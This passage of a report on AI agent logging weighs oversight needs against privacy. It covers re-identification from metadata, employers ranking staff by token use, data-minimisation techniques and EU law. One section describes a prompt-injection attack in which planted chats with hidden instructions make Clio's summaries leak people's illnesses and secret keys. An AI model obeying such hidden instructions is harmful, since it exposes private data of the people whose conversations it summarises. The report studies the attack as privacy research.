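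The fields provide 6 more bits than are needed to identify the unusual employee, so she would still be identifiable even with some overlap between them. An organisation that checked only the average would conclude that its data were fairly safe.

Telemetry also contains far more than three facts about each person. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. Knowing only the place and time of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. Singling out one person among 1.1 million takes about 20 bits of information.

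To put a name to a singled-out record, someone needs a few facts from elsewhere, which colleagues often have. A manager who remembers that one of her staff worked late on Tuesday and came in on Saturday could find the code that fits, then read the metadata of every other run under that code. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on such attacks as a reason why codes don't solve the privacy problem in AI logs. Changing the codes every month may not solve it either. Jeong and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues in which people's patterns of website visits stayed recognisable for years.

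### What agents add to ordinary logs

Most software records one kind of activity, such as meetings in a calendar or leave in a personnel system. An agent works across a person's mail, files and purchases, and its trace records the steps together. Suppose an employee asks her agent to free up Thursday morning for an appointment. The metadata might show that the agent opened a fertility clinic's booking tool, requested half a day's leave and declined a meeting with her manager. The Stanford researchers had to connect a cardiologist, a drugstore and a hotline themselves, but a shared trace identifier already connects the agent's steps.

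The records also cover people who never used the agent, such as the sender of an email, a job applicant or a colleague whose salary is in a spreadsheet. They may not know that an agent processed their data, and they had no chance to refuse. Phone records again suggest how quickly the number of people grows. The 546 volunteers in Mayer and Mutchler's report had contacted 33,688 different phone numbers, about 62 for each volunteer. Stanford News reports an estimate that investigators could reach about 25,000 people by starting with one phone and following its contacts' contacts.

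Leaving out the content probably protects these third parties better than it protects the user. Every record has a code for the user, while the recipient of an email is normally in the tool call's arguments, which are left out. But file names and error messages can also contain names, and someone with access to the mail server's log could match a `send_email` call to a message by its time and find out who received it.

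### Using the records to rate staff

An employer can use metadata against employees without guessing their illnesses or religion. Several companies have judged their staff by token counts, which contain no content, or by similar figures.

Microsoft required its developers to use AI and made usage a core measure in their appraisals, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). Accenture tied senior employees' chances of promotion to their use of its AI tools. Amazon posted usage figures on internal leader boards, and some workers automated unnecessary tasks to improve their ranking. Amazon took the boards offline after the Financial Times wrote about this in May 2026. That October, it revised its guidelines for engineers, which no longer treat usage as the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’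 to look productive*. But Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon still considers the figures relevant.

Meta factored AI use into performance reviews, according to *Meta’s embrace of AI is making its employees miserable*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. In September 2026, the company told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that Meta calls this a clarification of what it had always done, while some employees call it a change.

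*当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that 26 employees sued Meta, claiming that the company considered token use when it chose whom to lay off and kept counting during sick leave and maternity leave. This is a second-hand account of one side's claims. If it is accurate, being ill or having a baby counted against employees, and nobody had to read their prompts. A gap of several months in someone's token use may also reveal that they took leave.

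Rating staff this way also makes the records less reliable. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that he inflated his token use because he feared others would think he used too little. An overseer looking for unusual runs would then have to sort through thousands of pointless ones, and might mistake them for normal behaviour. Employees who want to hide something could move that work to a private account, which would keep it out of the records.

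These reports concern usage dashboards rather than logs kept for oversight, but a company could compute the same figures from its agent telemetry. An analyst quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, expects informal leaderboards to quickly become formal criteria for performance reviews.

### When the records get out

An employee independently built Meta's best-known leader board, which covered the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues, named the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete* that the board closed two days after the press wrote about it, with a notice blaming people for sharing its data outside the company. One employee could collect everybody's figures, and many others could read them, without breaking into anything.

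That leak did limited harm, since token totals reveal little about what anyone was doing. Leaks of content are worse. Jeong and colleagues mention configuration mistakes at OpenAI and at xAI's Grok that let search engines index users' private prompts. A leak of joined agent traces would fall somewhere between the two, because it would expose no prompts but could show which employee's agent contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer or a competitor's recruiter, and when.

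Joining records from several vendors increases this risk, because the central database contains records of activity that no single vendor could see. If the employer also sends its telemetry to an outside monitoring company, that company holds another copy, probably alongside many other customers' records, and thieves could steal them all in one break-in.

### What access limits and short retention leave

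A defender of collecting metadata can reply that most of this harm depends on who can read the records and how long they are kept. Letting only a few investigators see individual figures would have prevented Meta's home-made leaderboard, and would stop a curious manager from looking for the code that matches her employee. Shorter retention also helps, since the observer in Jeong's test usually learned about half as many traits from three sessions as from seven.

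But six to ten traits from three sessions is still a lot. Those seven sessions represented one week of use, so even a 30-day store would contain about four times as much data. Deletion also doesn't remove anything that somebody has already copied into an appraisal or a layoff list.

Access limits protect people least from the organisation that sets them. The managers at Microsoft and Amazon who used the figures presumably had permission to see them. An employer can collect telemetry for security, restrict it to the security team, and later give the personnel department access. Employment and data protection law may forbid this, but employees would find it hard to notice. When Meta began recording its US employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI models, it gave them no way to opt out on company laptops. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Meta doesn't use the data for any other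 purpose, but employees have no obvious way to check this.

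## How can overseers get what they need from less data?

An organisation can't misuse or leak a record it never had. It can reduce its agent data at several points, from the software that writes each span to the statistics it publishes. Cutting data earlier means that fewer companies and machines handle it, but also makes the missing data harder to recover when an investigator needs it.

### Leaving the text out at the source

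OpenTelemetry's conventions already leave text out of logs by default, and an overseer can still catch loops and errors without it. But such a log would not contain the hidden instruction in the scenario that Chen and colleagues describe, and turning on text recording afterwards won't recover it.

The agent's software can narrow this gap by recording a few facts about the text before discarding it. For an email, it could record whether the recipient works for the company and whether an attachment came from the personnel folder. An overseer could then find every run that sent personnel files outside the company without reading any emails. This only works for questions that somebody thought of in advance, and each extra fact makes it a little easier to single out a person.

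### Redacting at the collector

The employer can use its collector to remove unwanted data, such as the email addresses and folder paths that Claude Cowork exports. The collector can either delete whole fields or search the text and remove anything that looks like a name or a card number.

Deleting fields by name works only as long as the names stay the same. If a vendor renames the field that holds message text, a rule that deletes the old name will let the text through. It is safer to list the fields to keep, because the collector then drops anything it doesn't recognise. Somebody will probably notice if the collector drops too much, but they might never notice an extra field of private text.

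Searching the text works well for standard formats such as email addresses, but much less well for everything else. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) told language models to describe 100 invented medical chats and leave out personally identifiable information. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 still gave the patient's illness in 49% of cases, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. A colleague might recognise the patient from such details. The model may have followed the instruction literally, since it mentioned names, locations and phone numbers but not illnesses.

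Redaction can also destroy evidence. A filter that removes account numbers would remove the one wrong number in the payment case. And the collector works on data after it has left the vendor, so the vendor may still have the full version.

### Codes that need a key

Investigators often need to know only whether two records contain the same value. Hashes let them check this without seeing the value, because the same text always produces the same hash and nobody can calculate the text from the hash.

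Hashing a number doesn't always hide it, because someone with the hash may be able to guess the original. If a bank's account numbers have nine digits, only a billion are possible, and a computer that hashes 10 million guesses a second will find the match in at most 100 seconds. An employee number such as E-1174 has only 10,000 possibilities, which the same computer can try in a thousandth of a second. Adding random text to the number before hashing it, known as salting, doesn't help much if the record also contains the salt, because the guesser can add it to each guess.

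A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. Without the key, nobody can check a guess at the original value, and a random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests HMAC, the usual keyed-hash method, for the fixed identifiers in audit records. Someone who has the key can still test a billion possible account numbers, so the protection depends on who holds the key.

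In the payment case, keyed codes could locate the error without revealing the account number. Suppose the software at every step replaced the number with a code made with the same key (shortened here):

| Where the account number appears | Code |
|---|---|
| Employer's supplier file | 7f3a |
| Invoice, as the assistant read it | 7f3a |
| Assistant's message to vendor B | c091 |
| Finance agent's supplier lookup | 7f3a |
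| Finance agent's call to the bank | c091 |

The number changed between the invoice and the assistant's message, so the mistake began with vendor A's assistant. Vendor B's agent then passed the wrong number on even though it didn't match the agent's own lookup. The codes don't show whether the assistant got a digit wrong or followed a hidden instruction to pay somebody else.

This only works if everyone writes the number the same way, since one extra space produces a different code. Vendors A and B would also both need the key, and either could use it to test guesses about the other's records. The employer could make the codes at its own collector instead, but then the real numbers have to reach the collector. If each vendor uses its own key, nobody, including the employer, can use the codes to match a person's records across products.

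Codes also do nothing to hide an unusual pattern of work, such as starting at 3 a.m.

### Keeping the text in a separate store

A code is no substitute for an email, because nobody can tell from it what the email was about. The email can go into a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive text, while the record keeps a pointer to it and a hash of it. An investigator who opens the email can recompute the hash to check that nobody has changed it. (For short, predictable texts such as "yes", the hash needs a key too.)

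Shah and Kathrotia built records along these lines, each containing identifiers, hashes, the permission in force, and labels that show where data came from and how far to trust it. Their software writes a record whenever data moves, for example when the agent reads a page, shortens its history, saves a memory or calls a tool. The records average 524 bytes, so a run of a thousand records takes about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text.

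They tested the format on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, and checked how often each kind of record led back to the exact step that caused the fault:

| Kind of record | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans for AI | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without the links showing where data came from | 48.3% |

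Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so real faults would probably be harder to trace. Still, the comparison suggests that well-chosen labels and links can replace much of the text in the main log. Some checks still needed the text. For example, when an agent condensed its history and dropped one of the user's conditions, a simple comparison missed the loss if the condition had been paraphrased.

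Screenshots don't fit this scheme. A hash can confirm that an image is the original but can't show what was on the screen, and the page has changed by the time anyone investigates. The organisation therefore has to archive the image itself, including whatever else was open at the time. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots for a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. They suggest storing only the relevant part of the screen, or blacking out personal data before archiving.

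### The payment record with less in it

The invented record of the payment could shrink as follows. The time, task, run, versions, delegation, permission and approval stay as they were.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Employee E-1174 | Code 58c2 |
| Payee's name | In full | Left out |
| Account number | In full | Code c091 |
| Amount | 4,800 euros | Under 5,000 euros |
| Account number from the supplier lookup | In the separate store | Code 7f3a |
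| Lookup matches payment | Not recorded | No |
| Bank's transfer number | In full | In full |
| Messages and reasoning | In a separate store until 2 April | The same, with a pointer and a hash |

An investigator with the reduced record can still do most of the work:

| Question | Can the investigator answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which agent paid, in which version, and when? | Yes |
| Did a person approve the payment? | Yes: nobody did |
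| Did the agent stay within its permission? | Yes |
| Did it pay a different account from the one it looked up? | Yes: the codes differ |
| Did vendor B's agent alter the number it received? | Yes, if vendor A's record has a code made with the same key |
| Which employee asked for the payment? | Only with the key |
| Which account received the money? | Only by giving the bank the transfer number |
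| Was it a slip or a fraud? | Not without the text |
| Do many payments fall just below the limit? | No |

The last question is hard to answer from rounded amounts. Somebody who splits large payments to avoid the 5,000-euro limit would leave a cluster of amounts such as 4,800 and 4,950, and recording each one only as "under 5,000" hides that cluster.

### Checking without storing

Software can monitor content in real time without storing it, by checking it as it passes, acting on it and keeping only the conclusion. Chan and colleagues note that cloud providers offered "no-logging" only on condition that this kind of monitoring for abuse stayed on.

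To apply some rules, the software must store a little data about past activity. A daily spending cap requires a running total, and a check for collusion might require the agents' recent prices. The software can keep those numbers without keeping any text.

The drawback of keeping only the monitor's verdicts is that nobody can check them. Without the content, a reviewer can't establish that the monitor stopped a harmless run, or go back and find an attack it missed. After Aim Labs found EchoLeak, for example, a company could have searched its agents' inputs for earlier attempts only if it had kept them. An organisation could measure how often its monitor is wrong by keeping the content of flagged runs and a small random sample of the rest, but this would mean reading some innocent people's work.

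### Deleting after a set period

A deployer that deletes content after 30 days holds about a twelfth as much as one that keeps it for a year, and it can suspend deletion for a particular run when an alert or complaint comes in. If the run involved several vendors, each of them has to suspend deletion. Suppose vendor A keeps the assistant's content for 30 days and vendor B keeps the finance agent's for 7. In the third week, the employer can find out what the assistant sent but not what the finance agent did with it. The employer could write the same retention period into both contracts, along with a right to have deletion suspended for a run by giving its trace identifier.

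An agent's memory can outlast any fixed retention period, so the record of the run in which somebody planted a false note may be deleted before the agent acts on the note. Shah and Kathrotia would therefore keep the parts of a conversation that fed a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. This would preserve the evidence, but if an agent runs for a long time and remembers a lot, many parts of its conversations would also be stored for a long time.

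### Contracts for zero data retention

Some customers won't accept even 30 days. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider keeps neither the request nor the answer after processing. AWS's *Data retention*, the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, defines zero retention as writing no request or response data to durable storage and sharing none with the model's developer. Such a contract may cover only one company in the chain. Vendor A could have zero retention with the developer of its model and still store every conversation itself, so an employer has to ask each company what it keeps.

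Privacy improves when a provider doesn't hold conversations, because nobody can steal them from the provider and it can't later find a new use for them. But people outside the contract may lose out. For example, a supplier whose payment went astray may have no evidence of what happened, even though it never agreed to that arrangement.

Ezell and colleagues argue that their proposed restrictions on who can get zero retention could also reduce some kinds of incidents, such as misuse. Choosing the criteria is difficult because hospitals, banks and law firms have the best reasons to want no copies kept, but their agents can also do some of the most serious harm.

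Anthropic tried restricting zero retention by model. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, as models whose prompts and outputs the company keeps for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation. Customers with zero retention could still use older models. Anthropic reasoned that some patterns of misuse aren't visible in a single exchange. Businesses objected that they couldn't easily use the most capable models with sensitive information, and Anthropic backed down in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that should eventually give these customers the privacy of zero retention, reportedly by having them keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention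 for a Workspace*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 still require 30 days' retention until a customer has Anthropic's express authorisation.

Having the customer keep the logs seems better than either banning zero retention or granting it freely. The provider has no logs to leak, and investigators can still get them from the customer. Eligibility for zero retention could depend on whether the customer keeps its own records for a minimum period, regardless of its industry. One drawback is that the customer controls the evidence about its own agents, and can keep only what the vendor exports. Another is that the provider can't see patterns across customers, so it may miss an attacker who tries something once at each of a hundred companies.

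### Summaries of many conversations

To learn how people use agents in general, an overseer doesn't need individual records at all. *Clio* (2024) introduced a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. It has four main stages:

1. A small language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details as far as it can.
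2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio drops those rated 1 or 2.

An overseer could use this to discover trends it hadn't thought to look for, such as many people starting to use agents to dispute parking fines. But discarding small groups also discards rare harms, unless they resemble something common.

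Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees can't open raw conversations through Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how, in spring 2026, the company let three outside groups design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

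### An attack on the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues found a way past all of Clio's protections. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention these facts and contain hidden instructions to reveal the details of similar chats. Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, so it discards these 49 if they are grouped alone. If the person's chat joins the group, Clio publishes a summary that may include the illness.

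They tested this on their own copy of Clio with 100 invented patients, mixing the patients' chats one at a time with 1,000 real ones. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right illness 22% of the time. With the summaries, an attacker who answered only when sure could name an illness for 65% of patients when Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, and 98% of those answers were right. When Clio ran on Anthropic's Claude models, for which Anthropic designed its prompts, the attacker could name an illness for 17% of patients, and all of those answers were right.

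The privacy rating at the end didn't help. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 summaries revealed an illness, and the rating model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, with the explanation that they contained no names.

The attack gets much harder as the number of chats grows. With five known symptoms and Claude models, it worked for 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic analyses millions of chats, so an attacker might have to insert a very large number. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and an outside audit of its 2026 pilot found no violations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider whether the outside researchers, or people they know, might plant chats to expose someone.

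Agent logs could be easier to attack than chat logs in one respect. An attacker needs accounts to get text into chat logs, but agents also read emails and web pages written by strangers, and this text may end up in their records. Agents also handle passwords. In another test with Claude models, the same method recovered 56 of 100 secret keys for online services, although the chats included a request for the key to appear unchanged, which made recovery easier.

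OpenAI's system for analysing ChatGPT use sorts chats into preset categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. This limits what a hidden instruction can do, though Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still pad out a rare category with his own chats. The overseer also can't discover a use that has no category.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, even if they already know a lot about everybody else. Take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include one person's records. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

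*Pr[result from D is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in E]*

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less one person's records can affect the result. At ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with those records as without them. Many systems use a slightly looser version that adds a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

Suppose an employer wants to publish how many agent runs sent data outside the company last month, and counts at most 10 runs per person. Including or leaving out one person then changes the count by at most 10. To hide a change of that size, the software adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest possible change divided by ε:

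*scale = 10 / 1 = 10*

*standard deviation = √2 × 10 ≈ 14*

About 95% of the time, the published count will be within 30 of the true one:

| True count | Likely published count |
|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,170 to 1,230 |
| 12 | −18 to 42 |

The noise hardly affects the larger count, but it makes the smaller one too unreliable to use. There is a 15% chance that 12 real cases come out as zero or less, and the same chance that zero cases come out as 12 or more.

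The cap on runs per person also hides heavy activity by one person's agent. If an employee's agent sends out 500 files in 500 runs, it adds only 10 to the count.

Publishing more often weakens privacy, because the values of ε add up. Someone who appears in 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 has a total ε of 52, which gives hardly any protection. Adding enough noise to each count to keep the year's total at 1 would raise the standard deviation to about 735, which would make even a count of 1,200 of little use.

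Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy for summary statistics. It suits figures that an organisation shares widely, such as how many runs use each tool. People who investigate rare harms need exact counts and individual alerts, so the organisation has to protect these by limiting who can see them.

### Differentially private summaries

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. The system, developed at Google, groups conversations much as Clio does. A language model then picks at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the groups' positions, their sizes and the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. A hidden instruction in a conversation might influence which keywords the first model picks, but it can't insert a sentence into the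 summary.

Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also turned up in the private ones. The totals for ε below add up the values they give for the separate stages:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Even "high privacy" gives a weak formal guarantee, since ε = 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a person with hundreds of them gets less protection.

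Language models that compared private summaries with ordinary ones preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be less impressed. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary summary was about Russian language support, while the private one was headed "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Noise can also make an empty group look large enough to publish. The system then gives the group random keywords, and the summary describes conversations that never took place.

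The noise helped against the attack on Clio. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Annamalai and colleagues chose these very loose settings for comparison and say real systems would need stricter ones. One of them, Kairouz, also helped develop Urania at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, so an independent test would be useful.

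*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on people's real prompts for creating and editing images. The method suited that study, which covered popular uses. The noise would probably hide a new kind of invoice fraud that affected a dozen agent runs, and the fraud's keywords might not be on the list.

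## What does the law require to be kept, and what does it limit?

In the European Union, the AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations do with data about people. The GDPR applies to nearly every agent that works for a person or handles a person's data, but the AI Act's logging duties apply to far fewer agents.

### What the AI Act requires

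Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, these logs are meant to help people spot new risks or major changes to the system, let the supplier follow its performance after release, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation.

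The Act sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, companies must work out the fields from the three purposes. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or reasoning traces, so it leaves open how much content a log needs.

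Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. The Act uses both words in its own way, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. If the agents in the payment case were high-risk, vendors A and B would be providers and the employer would be a deployer. (Chan and colleagues would call the vendors deployers.)

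Both duties cover only the logs that a company controls, so an employer that receives no logs from its vendors has little to keep. Article 13 helps slightly by requiring the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. But it doesn't require vendors A and B to use the same format or pass on a trace identifier.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The earlier date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

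### Why many agents fall outside the high-risk class

Whether a system is in the high-risk class depends mainly on what it is for. According to the National Law Review's summary, Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The credit entry concerns people's creditworthiness, so an agent that pays suppliers isn't on the list, regardless of the amount. A coding agent that can delete a company's database is normally outside the class too.

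Earlier proposals for agent logs focus instead on what an agent can do. Ezell and colleagues want longer retention when an agent can use someone's account to buy things, but that ability alone doesn't make an agent high-risk under the Act.

Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed areas from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The official text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex confirms that a provider relying on the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system, and that national authorities should be able to request the assessment. An overseer would then have a document explaining why the system isn't high-risk, but no right under Article 12 to expect logs from it.

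An employer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. Suppose the personnel department starts using vendor A's office assistant to rank job applicants, although vendor A never intended it for that. Under Article 25, the employer may then become the provider and take on the provider's duties, including logging. To notice this, the employer would need some record of what its staff use the assistant for. Calls to the recruitment system would be a clue, even if the record left out the text of the applications.

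Companies still have to classify borderline cases with little official help. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification around the time legislators agreed the final text of the Omnibus.

### Two standards for AI logs

Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging in general, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that connects logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the European draft as a layer on top of the international standard, which supplies the technical specification.

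The 2025 draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards) makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. A log entry usually combines metadata, such as a time and a source, with content, which can range from an error message to a screenshot. The draft includes interactions between AI systems as a source of log data, for example when one system hands over a decision to another. It could therefore cover vendor A's assistant delegating a payment to vendor B's agent.

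Logs must let people connect several events if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. But VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. Both vendors could therefore follow the draft and still produce records with different field names and no shared identifier. The employer would need OpenTelemetry's conventions, or something like them, to join the records.

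The draft lets each organisation decide how to balance evidence against privacy, but the system's documentation must justify how the organisation selects events to log and any limits it sets for privacy reasons. VDE adds that logs should contain user IDs only where privacy permits. The draft's introduction says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Ezell and colleagues use the same point as their main argument for complete logs.

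The European draft is stricter in some places. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't occur, so a missing approval could itself be an event, much like the explicit "no person" entry in the invented payment record. If a possible harm is irreversible, the organisation must also keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its source, which could take years if, for example, a hiring agent is slightly biased.

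However, the European draft would do little about the misdirected payment even if it applied. It defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only if it can lead to one of these. It also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough to check that the system matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. A finance agent that pays the wrong account could pass that check if it was running the right version on the kind of task it was built for, and its log might not contain the account number.

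Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith described ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft and prEN 18229-1 as open for comments, a stage called the enquiry. In November 2026, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, and *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

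That would leave companies about six months before the first logging duties apply. The main legal benefit of following a European standard is that authorities presume the company complies with the law. Publication alone doesn't give companies this benefit because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must first review the standard and then list it in the EU's Official Journal.

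To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to let some AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If the bodies use this shortcut for the logging standard, a gap pointed out now could remain in the first edition.

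### What the GDPR limits

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. Article 2(7), as amended, makes exceptions only for Articles 4a and 59. Article 4a concerns the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, which is relevant to anyone who wants to check a hiring agent's decisions by sex or ethnicity. For ordinary agent logs, the usual GDPR rules apply:

| GDPR rule | What it means for agent logs |
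|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The organisation states why it collects a record, and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose |
| Data minimisation | Each field has to be necessary for that purpose |
| Storage limitation | The organisation deletes or anonymises records once the purpose no longer needs them |
| Legal basis | One of six legal grounds has to cover the processing |
| Impact assessment | If the risk to people is likely to be high, the organisation assesses it before it starts |

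The GDPR doesn't list which fields may be logged or set a number of days for keeping them. An organisation can therefore defend quite detailed logs, but it has to be able to explain them. Ezell and colleagues' argument for complete logs is harder to use under data minimisation, because it would justify keeping anything forever. It better supports keeping complete logs for a short period, with few people allowed to read them, than keeping a year of everybody's prompts.

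The legal basis for keeping logs depends on the kind of agent. A company that must keep logs under the AI Act can rely on that obligation, but only for the records the Act requires. For other agents, a private employer will usually rely on its legitimate interests. It then has to show that it has a genuine interest, such as investigating wrong payments, that it needs the data for this purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Consent is rarely a good alternative at work, because European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse. People whose emails the agent reads have also usually had no chance to consent.

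Legitimate interests aren't enough for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, which also require an exception under Article 9. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A record of an employee's calls to a fertility clinic's booking tool might therefore count as health data, even if it contains none of the text exchanged. That is a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to replace such tool names with a placeholder.

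If an employer replaces names with codes but holds the key, the GDPR still applies to its records. But in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The GDPR might therefore not apply to the records held by an outside monitoring company that received only codes. The company would still have to consider whether unusual patterns could identify someone, such as the only employee who starts work at 3 a.m.

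Combining agent logs from different vendors will often require an impact assessment. The European authorities' guidelines list nine signs of high risk and suggest that an assessment is usually required when two are present. An employer that records its staff's agent runs and combines them across vendors may show at least three, because it monitors people systematically, combines datasets, and does this to employees, who are in a weak position to object.

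### Rules on monitoring staff

In December 2024, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company 40,000 euros for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company's software counted employees as inactive if they didn't type or move the mouse for 3 to 15 minutes, and regularly took screenshots. CNIL also objected to constant filming and to the lack of an impact assessment. The inactivity figures are the closest to agent telemetry, as they contained no text. They were a poor measure of work, since an employee in a meeting or on the phone would look idle. An employee waiting for an agent to finish a long task could also look idle.

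Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, advised employers in June 2024 to keep the metadata of staff emails for no more than about 21 days. Employers who want to keep it longer must justify this and may need a union agreement or the labour inspectorate's permission. In 2025, the Garante fined the Lombardy region 50,000 euros in a case that involved 90 days of email metadata and 12 months of web browsing logs.

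The Italian advice is about email systems rather than agent traces, but a trace can contain a time and a user code for every email the agent sends. An employer in Italy would therefore be unwise to assume the advice is irrelevant.

In Germany, works councils have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The courts have interpreted this broadly, so it can apply even if the employer doesn't plan to use the data for monitoring. Article 2(11) of the AI Act permits such rules by letting countries and collective agreements protect workers more strongly than the Act does.

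Software that analyses agent logs can fall under the AI Act. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A simple leaderboard of token counts probably isn't an AI system, but a model that reads traces and rates each employee could well be a high-risk one. Its provider would then have to build in logging, and the employer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

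### What regulators have published about agents

A January 2026 report on agentic AI from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) emphasises that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The risks it lists include purposes that are too broad, access to more data than a task needs, and uncertainty about which company in a chain is responsible. The report looks ahead at the technology and isn't formal guidance, but its concern about broad purposes applies directly to logs. An employer that gives an agent the purpose "help with office work" will struggle to explain which records of that work are necessary.

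The Spanish authority, AEPD, followed in February 2026 with a longer guide to agents and data protection. It emphasizes an agent's memory, which can carry personal data from one task into another. Deleting a log after 30 days achieves little if the agent's memory keeps the same facts.

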